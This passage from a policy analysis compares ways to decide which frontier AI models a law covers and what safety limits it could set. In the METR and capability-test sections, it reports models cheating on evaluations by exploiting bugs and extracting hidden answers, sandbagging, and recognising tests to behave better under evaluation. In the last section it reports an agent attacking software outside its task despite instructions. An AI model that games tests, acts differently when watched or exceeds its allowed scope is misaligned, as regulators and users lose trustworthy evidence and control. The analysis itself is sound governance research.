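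But the compute known before release may no longer settle what the released model can do. Developers can also improve answers by spending more computation on each question. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts from which it or another program picks the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

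effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times its normal computation on a question, the effective exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model then performs roughly like one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27, but its training compute under the law is still 10^24 FLOP. Ord takes the 0.7 from research that puts the value between 0.5 and 1, so the result could be between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

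With many techniques, performance eventually stops improving however much computation the model uses at inference, although Ord notes that companies were quickly raising this limit. The gains from extra inference are largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Heavy inference is also expensive, because a company that uses 100 times more computation per task can serve only 1% as many tasks with the same chips. This slows mass use but offers little protection against an attacker who needs good answers to only a few questions.

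Ord wrote when reports suggested that companies were gaining little from pre-training beyond the scale of GPT-4, but training compute has kept growing since. If a company uses the extra inference during training, for instance to generate private training data, the EU's count of training compute already includes it. Ord's objection therefore applies mainly to computation after release.

Ord sees a basic difficulty with counting inference compute toward a threshold. Thresholds are meant to pick out dangerous models, but the amount of inference compute depends on how someone uses a model, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. He suggests a two-tier rule that would cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developer has trained it further to benefit from large amounts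 of inference compute.

This keeps the test tied to the model, but Ord thinks it adds complexity and makes the threshold less clear. Someone would have to decide how much benefit from inference is enough. The further training he describes is now common among leading developers, so the lower threshold could become the one that matters for most of them. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above 10^24 FLOP and knew of none above 10^26, so all of the developers covered then would have been covered by the lower threshold.

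### What the legal definitions leave out

Test scores are easier to manipulate than compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can choose which tests to report, or build a model that does badly on a known test while keeping the ability being tested. Reducing compute makes the model worse if the methods stay the same. Cloud companies also bill by chip-hours, which gives an outsider a record to compare with the compute the developer reports.

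A compute figure can be reported honestly and still be incomplete. Pistillo and Villalobos find four gaps in the legal definitions and propose a counting rule for each. They analysed Biden's executive order, the EU Act and California's vetoed SB 1047 before the Commission issued its guidelines and California passed SB 53.

| Gap | Their estimate | Proposed counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 14.4% more compute gives a detectable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several |
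| Model reuse | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover any model whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold for reused models to 10^25 (US) and 10^24 (EU) |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 (US) and 5 × 10^24 (EU), or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 |
| Run-time compute | 100 to 1,000 times more per request replaces about 100 times the training compute | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

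The 15% rule is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what amounts to retraining. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, and one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves general ability. Test loss varies by about 1% at random, so they require a 2% improvement. By the scaling formula above, this takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

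SB 53 and the Commission already count all fine-tuning by the developer, so adopting the 15% rule now would loosen the law. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25, or 13% of that, for fine-tuning, the total is 9 × 10^25 under the 15% rule but 1.02 × 10^26 under SB 53. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning of large models had never exceeded about 14% of pre-training compute. That is no longer true, since fine-tuning made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek's R1. A 15% minimum is also too high to be safe, because Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

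Model reuse means training a new model with the help of an existing one, as in distillation. The tenfold saving in compute is an upper estimate from mixed evidence. In one experiment the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, while some of the other examples are reductions in model size rather than compute. Covering every model distilled from a frontier model would be simpler to apply than a lower threshold, but it would also cover very small models. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, New York chose this option in the original text of the RAISE Act, which has since been replaced.

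In model expansion, a developer adds untrained weights to a trained model and trains the larger one. The EU's cumulative total probably covers both stages, so it would miss only the compute saved by not starting from scratch. The proposed thresholds reduce 10^26 by that saving. A 50% saving gives 5 × 10^25, and a 76% saving gives 2.4 × 10^25, rounded down to 2 × 10^25. A 20% saving would justify lowering the threshold only to 8 × 10^25. Much of the evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards, which makes it hard to choose between these figures.

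For run-time compute, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the efficient amount per request, which is about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24. If the developer has the model use 10^14 instead, a thousand times more, they treat the training total as 10^26, two orders of magnitude higher. Ord's formula gives a similar result. The trade-off extends further in mathematics and coding, where five or six extra orders of magnitude per request replace three or four in training. Neither the EU's threshold nor SB 53's counts run-time compute. To apply this adjustment, a regulator would have to decide whether to use the default setting, the highest setting the developer offers, or whatever a customer can arrange with their own software.

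*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists inference, distillation and cheap fine-tuning among the reasons compute thresholds become less effective. Each correction for these gaps makes the total less a count of operations and more an estimate of what those operations are worth. Heim and Koessler advise against using such an estimate, known as "effective compute", in regulation. There is no agreed way to measure the performance it depends on, and an outsider would need to know a company's secret methods to check it. A more complete count would track capability better but lose some of the simplicity that makes compute hard to misstate.

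### The cliff at a fixed line

Compute thresholds create a cliff effect, in which a developer whose total rises from 9.9 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26 operations takes on a new set of legal duties even though its model has hardly changed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to get by with less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a developer might stop training early and release a model that makes more mistakes than it would have with further training.

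The scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how much a developer would lose by stopping at 10^26 operations. If it had planned 1.14 × 10^26, its test loss would be about 2% higher, which is barely detectable. If it had planned 5 × 10^26, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4, its test loss would be about 27% higher. A company competing to build the best model is unlikely to accept that to avoid publishing a safety framework. The cliff should therefore matter most to developers whose plans were already close to the threshold, and to those for whom compliance is expensive relative to the training run.

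The sharp cutoff would matter less if the threshold marked a known change in danger. Hooker objects that none of the policies justifies choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure. She would replace the fixed figure with a percentile of each year's models and an index that combines several measures of risk. The EU makes its cutoff less rigid by allowing exceptions both above and below it. The states' revenue test spares smaller companies the heavier duties, but it adds a second cutoff at $500 million.

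A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the yearly increase growing over time. Meanwhile, better algorithms let more capable models stay below the threshold. It can therefore cover too many models and still miss capable ones, and moving it in either direction makes one of these problems worse.

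### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who make the best case for compute thresholds, accept most of these objections. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties, while burdensome or final decisions should depend on a better measure. Passing the threshold would lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment.

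*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that if a registration rule covers too many companies, some of them do more paperwork than the legislature intended, but the government learns who is building the most powerful models. This argument is strong for notices and published frameworks, but weaker for an annual outside audit like the one in Illinois, which costs more and needs qualified auditors, who may be scarce.

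Defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute cannot show whether a model is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The argument for compute as a first filter does not support proposals to ban training above a second, higher threshold. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk is a borderline case, which Heim and Koessler accept provided the detailed rules match safeguards to test results rather than to compute alone.

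A more serious weakness of the filter is that it can miss dangerous models. Suppose five of 100 new models are dangerous, and the threshold selects 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. Good testing can clear the 16 harmless models selected, but the fifth dangerous model is among the 80 that nobody examines, so no later test corrects that mistake. Lowering the threshold makes such a miss less likely but requires more testing.

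Even for the models it selects, a compute threshold is only as useful as the examination that follows. In California, developers largely carry out that examination themselves.

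## Triggers based on capability, company size, reach or official designation

A legislature that does not want to rely on training compute could base coverage on what a model can do, how large its developer is, how many people use the model, or an official's decision. All four triggers already appear in some law or executive order. They differ in who supplies the answer and when:

- Capability: the developer or an outside tester measures a model's abilities, once there is a model to test.
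- Company size: the company's accounts show its revenue or spending, usually before training starts.
- Reach: the companies that host the model count its users after release.
- Designation: an official decides that a particular model is covered, on whatever evidence the official has by then.

### Levels that developers set themselves

The leading developers already apply capability thresholds to their own models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the points at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that, under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies still write the thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results.

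OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level.

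Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for significant help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Another assessor with the same evidence might have decided otherwise, because words such as "significantly" have no agreed measure.

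These definitions describe the feared harm far more directly than a count of operations does. A company can use them because the people who wrote them also apply them. If they were written into law, a developer, a regulator and a court would all have to reach the same answer when applying them.

A law that covers only models with dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to test for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call this incentive perverse because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about such abilities. They add that dangerous properties may first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A law can avoid the first problem by requiring tests from every developer above a threshold based on something other than capability, so that developers cannot avoid regulation by skipping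 the tests.

### The EU's test of high-impact capabilities

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is technically a presumption about capability. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the EU AI Act's *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The required level of capability therefore rises as the best models improve, and an unchanged model can fall below it. But the definition includes no method for measuring capability and doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced".

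*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests combining a model's results on several standard tests into one score, which the regulator compares with the score of a reference model it has chosen. The worked example uses 33 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds the weighted combination of results that accounts for the most variation between models, in this case 69%. To calculate a model's score, the regulator writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that test's weight (3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5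 and 1.98 for HumanEval), adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99, and nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o itself. Mistral Large scores 0.94 and would have reached the threshold with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the ranking changed little when they removed a test or added random errors to the results. This finding is reassuring about the method as a whole, but less so for a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

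The study proposes testing models in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. A model that reaches 65% then takes GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative minimum scores of 40% and 45%, before any of the remaining tests.

The staged procedure can wrongly clear a strong model, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. R1 came 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before answering, while DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek developed it from, came fifth. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so the procedure would have cleared it after one test. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and present the ranking only as an illustration. A regulator would need someone to notice when a strong model had scored implausibly low.

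A developer could also produce a low score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the study's proposal, developers could not train on the test questions and would have to run each test in a prescribed way, including the style of prompt and the number of runs to average. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same method, its result would replace the developer's. According to the study, reputation should also discourage low scores, since customers look at the same tests. That deterrent would be weaker if a developer could give the regulator one score and advertise a higher one from a better setup.

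Tests also become outdated. The study suggests that HumanEval may no longer have separated the best models by May 2025, and it recommends revising the tests and the threshold every six months. It does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under the EU AI Act. The Commission could legally adopt something similar, because *Article 51* of the Act empowers it to supplement benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts.

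General ability is still only a proxy for danger. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model behind the frontier might still help with a cyberattack. He would add tests for specific harms and reserve the expensive ones for models above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses. But tests of harm are less mature than tests of general ability, and the EU would be relying on them in law while researchers are still developing them.

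### When one model has several scores

Two results from 2026 show how hard it would be to write a capability threshold into a statute. In the first, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

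The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

- As failures, which is METR's standard rule: 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Left out altogether: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes: over 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

If a law covered models with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the standard rule and covered under the other two. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

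No scoring rule is obviously right for a law. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, which could keep it out of the regime. If cheating counts as success, a badly built test could bring in a weak model. When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, it lost all its data on several long tasks, which were among the most informative. A tester could fix the bugs the model exploited and rerun the tasks, but this takes time and the model may find others. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers using the same scoring rule could still get different results.

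METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Experts can reach a fairly firm view even when no single number is reliable, but a law that relied on such a view would work more like official designation than a fixed threshold.

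The second result concerns GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

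ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. If a law set its threshold between 63% and 96%, whether it covered Astra would depend only on the harness. If the law set the threshold at 50% and required the Standard harness, coverage would depend on the effort setting, because Astra reached 50% at the three highest settings but not at the three lowest.

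ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A legal test that ranks models against each other, as the EU's does, requires the Standard harness. To assess what an attacker could achieve, a law should use something closer to the Provider Adapter, since an attacker will use the best tools available.

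Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra's score was about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's, not thirteen. A change of setup also helped the older model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the company's scores.

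A statutory capability threshold would therefore have to specify at least:

- the test and its version, including whether the questions are public
- the version of the model, since developers may have one with safeguards and one without
- the harness and any tools the model may use
- the effort, including the reasoning setting, the number of attempts, and the time and money that testers spend on getting the best performance
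- the scoring rule for cheating and unfinished answers, and whether the best estimate or one end of its confidence interval counts

If a statute sets a capability threshold without specifying how to test for it, a developer can choose test conditions that keep its model below the threshold, but a statute that includes these details would soon be out of date. It therefore makes sense for the legislature to name the capability that concerns it and for an agency to maintain the test.

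Even a perfect capability test would produce its results late. According to Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after its release, when others begin to use it. A capability threshold can therefore hardly replace an earlier trigger for deciding which models the regulator should test.

### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer rather than the model. Their case rests on three claims:

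1. Some serious risks come from how a company operates. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination.
2. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so a trigger based on the company needs fewer revisions.
3. Frontier development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only five to ten American firms do it, so spending is a practical way to find them.

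One sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company could then report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using. Nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned or combined model counts as a new one, a question that takes up much of the Commission's guidance on compute.

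The state laws, by contrast, apply their heavier duties only to a company that has passed the compute threshold and also meets the $500 million revenue test.

Research spending is a better sign of frontier work than revenue, but it is harder to check. Revenue appears in ordinary accounts, while applying the $1 billion clause would require someone to decide which projects aim at models with broad, human-like reasoning. For example, a laboratory might raise $3 billion from investors, spend $1.5 billion of it on research in a year and sell nothing. The clause would cover it as soon as it planned that spending, but the heavier duties in the state laws would not apply until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

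A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already handle this problem in other fields, for example with tests of common control in banking, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. The state laws count affiliates to prevent this kind of splitting.

The harder objection is that a small but capable developer can fall below the threshold. If 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, a start-up could train a frontier model and spend $200 million in the year, a fifth of the $1 billion threshold. California would still treat it as a frontier developer, with lighter duties. A start-up that distilled a capable model for much less would be outside both regimes.

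Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Their argument supports regulating large companies as companies, but not making size the only trigger, at least if the aim is to prevent biological or cyber attacks that a small company's model could also assist.

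### Reach

The EU AI Act says that systemic risk increases with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. If readers counted, almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

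Under one proposal, any company that offers models to enough people would report monthly user counts for each model. A person would count as a user after sending more than a set number of requests in the month. The regulator would add up the counts from all the companies offering the same model, because its developer may not know how many people use it through other companies.

Many people use a model through another company's app. Suppose an app with two million users sends all its requests through one account with the developer. The developer would report one user, which is almost useless as a measure of reach, but the app's operator would report two million. The regulator would add these to get 2,000,001, and the extra one would make no practical difference.

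Röttger and colleagues reject downloads and news coverage as measures of reach because both reflect popularity rather than use. They also reject surveys because respondents often don't know which version of a model they are using. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report, and a trigger in the millions. They propose collecting reports for several months before setting either figure, since nobody yet knows how users are distributed.

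Reach measures a different kind of risk from the other triggers. The study mainly covers bias and misinformation, which may have a small effect on each person but a large one on society when millions use the same model. Such harms can come from a mediocre model in ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues also write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". The number of users is a poor guide to the risk from biological weapons, because one capable attacker with one account may be enough.

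The number of users is also unknown until after release, and it can change from month to month. Reach is therefore a reasonable trigger for duties to monitor bias in widely used models, but a poor one for duties developers must meet before release.

### Official designation

Designation lets an official use judgement where a fixed threshold would misclassify a model. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That number is far below the millions of users that Röttger and colleagues have in mind,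 but it is only one of the criteria.

The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU AI Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the designation. Designation lets the Commission cover a distilled model that performs like a frontier model but was trained with far less compute. California's SB 53 has no equivalent power, so a model trained with just under 10^26 operations stays outside the law unless the legislature changes the definition.

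The United States also has a form of designation, but it carries no legal duties. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order leaves the threshold for a "covered frontier model" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, in consultation with other officials, and gives no figure itself.

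A developer can ask whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Because the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, it would miss a model whose main danger was biological.

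Secrecy makes the test harder to manipulate, since a developer cannot train a model to fail questions the developer has never seen. But Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warns that the classified process gives developers little idea of where the threshold is. Such secrecy is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but it would be much harder to defend if fines depended on the designation, because developers would need to know enough about the test to plan for it and challenge the result.

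### Comparing and combining the triggers

The table rates each trigger as a way to find models that could cause rare, severe harm. Training compute is included for comparison.

| Trigger | Known before release | Hard to manipulate | Tracks severe risk | Cost to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Fairly, apart from gaps in what counts | Roughly | Low |
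| Capability | Partly, and only late in development | Only if the regulator can repeat the tests | Best, if the test measures the dangerous ability | High, with frequent updates |
| Company size | Yes, from accounts or budgets | Fairly, if affiliates count | Weakly, because small developers escape | Very low for revenue, higher for research spending |
| Reach | No | Fairly, if every host reports | Poorly | Moderate, with monthly reports |
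| Designation | Only if the official acts early | Depends on the evidence | Potentially well | High for each model |

The main reason to combine triggers is that no single one does well on every criterion. The result depends heavily on whether a law requires all of the triggers or any one of them. Suppose two triggers each select 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A law that requires both would cover 64% of the dangerous models and 4% of the harmless ones, while a law that requires either would cover 96% and 36%.

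In practice the mistakes overlap, because a small developer with an efficient model can fall below both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Letting either threshold trigger the rules would therefore help less than these figures suggest. A capability test complements a compute threshold better, because it can identify an efficient model that the compute threshold misses.

California, New York and Illinois apply their heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold, which keeps costs down but misses more of the dangerous models. The EU starts with a compute threshold, lets providers argue that a model above it is not dangerous, and uses designation to add dangerous models that fall below it. The EU's approach is better suited to rare, severe harms, where missing one dangerous model can be far worse than examining several harmless ones.

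A legislature could improve on both by using each trigger for what it does best. A developer that passed either a compute or a research-spending threshold would have to notify the regulator and run prescribed capability tests. The results would determine which safeguards a model needs, but the developer would stay covered regardless of the results. It would therefore gain nothing by not looking for dangerous abilities, although it might still try to get a low score. Official designation would be available for exceptions.

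Officials can designate only models they know about. A provider whose model stays below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission under the compute rule. If a small company builds an efficient model, the first warning may be a surprisingly high test score after release. If the company has also published the weights, anyone may already have a copy by the time the Commission decides whether to designate the model.

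## Safety limits that a law could require

A company above the threshold needs to know what the law expects of it. A legislature can write that duty in three ways, which the example of lorry drivers helps to tell apart:

- A prescribed limit sets a number for something the company controls, such as nine hours of driving a day.
- A required outcome names a result and leaves the method to the company. No driver may be too tired to drive safely.
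- A planning duty makes the company write its own safety rules and keep to them. Every haulier must publish a policy on fatigue and follow it.

An inspector can enforce the nine-hour limit just by reading the log. To enforce the rule against tired driving, the inspector must show that a driver was dangerously tired, which may be possible only after a crash. An inspector enforces a fatigue policy by comparing what the haulier did with the policy it wrote, so fourteen hours at the wheel is lawful if the policy allows it.

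### What a frontier AI framework must contain

California, New York and Illinois all chose planning duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that each state requires large developers to adopt a frontier AI framework. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 list the same ten subjects. The framework must describe how the developer approaches:

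- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
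- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its own staff carry all this out
- managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The statutes list the subjects a developer's framework must cover but do not specify what it must say about them. A developer could cover safeguards by promising to release a model only if they block 99.99% of test attacks, or by promising only that they will be "appropriate". The precise promise is more useful to the public but easier to break. In Illinois, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, according to the National Law Review. Developers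 therefore have a reason to write vaguely, and neither statute sets a minimum level of detail.

### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's version of a planning duty is stricter about the decision to release a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, although following it is not conclusive proof that they do. For models with systemic risk, a provider that signs the Code divides each major risk into tiers. These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. The provider also describes the safeguards each tier needs and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

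Suppose a provider's top tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks. The Code requires a safety margin, because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability and attackers may get around its safeguards. The provider might therefore treat a model that scores 65% as already in the top tier.

A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it reviews risks before release, but prohibits it from releasing a dangerous model only if the developer's own framework does.

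The provider still decides what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must define their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust them just before a release. But the Code lets a provider update its framework if it records how and why and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The provider can express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Even "measurable" tiers leave room for judgement. In a template framework by METR, the example tier for cyberattack depends on how sophisticated an attack the model can carry out by itself, which two assessors could judge differently.

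### Capping the failure rate of safeguards

A law could instead set a number for the failure rate of safeguards under test, the estimated probability of catastrophic harm, the share of agent activity that someone monitors, or the security level of stored model weights. It could also specify how a company divides its compute between safety and other work, if a regulator could check compute use.

The failure rate looks like the easiest of these to measure. It is the share of attempts in which the model gives help that a safeguard should have blocked. A developer or an outside tester can measure it with access to the model and a set of harmful requests. The earlier cap of one failure in 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon is an example of a limit on this rate.

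A test with no failures does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the upper bound to one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total, and if two fail, about 63,000.

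Raman and colleagues say testers can compare either the average test result or the upper end of its confidence interval with a threshold. The two methods can give different answers when the result is near the cap. For example, two failures in 30,000 trials give a measured rate of one in 15,000, which meets the cap, but the upper bound is about one in 4,800, which does not. They would treat an interval that overlaps the threshold as a reason to test a larger sample.

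Requiring 30,000 clean trials can fail models that are well within the limit. A model with a true rate of one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. Developers could also abuse the requirement if they may choose which results to report. A model with a true rate at the cap has a 5% chance of passing, so a developer that runs the whole test 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one clean result. To prevent this, the law would have to make developers register each test in advance and report every result.

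The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 300 different attacks and reword each one 100 times, they have 30,000 requests, but the rewordings of one attack will probably succeed or fail together. The test then provides little more information than 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is closer to one in 100 than to one in 10,000.

The trials also may not represent what attackers do. An attacker keeps trying until a method works, then reuses it and may share it. Raman and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that people could get around virtually all safeguards with cleverly worded prompts or remove them by fine-tuning. They therefore recommend that some thresholds apply to what the model can do without safeguards.

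Models that recognise tests undermine both assumptions. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test requests and always refuses those, but fails on one in 1,000 of all other requests. Its measured failure rate is one in 10,000, so it meets the cap, but its failure rate with real users is ten times higher. Adding more trials does not help if they all share the clue that gives the test away. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra tracks cases in which the model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. But OpenAI measures this from the model's written reasoning, so it can miss cases in which the model recognises a test but does not mention it there.

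A developer can lower the measured failure rate without making the model safer. It can fill the test with crude requests that any model would refuse, train the model on the test's wording, or use a lenient grader. A grader that misses half of the harmful answers halves the measured rate. An outside body that keeps its requests secret and grades the answers itself could prevent most of this, but the model might still recognise that it is being tested.

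### What a cap would have done to GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured a much higher failure rate in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. On 28 September 2026, the institute published results from simulated security tests in which agents attacked software outside the scope of their task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

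A 10% cap on the failure rate would have stopped Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol, and a 5% cap would have stopped both. Both models' failure rates are far above one in 10,000. Catching a model that fails often takes far fewer runs than certifying one that fails rarely. Ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure if the true rate is 29.2%, but only a 0.1% chance if it is one in 10,000.

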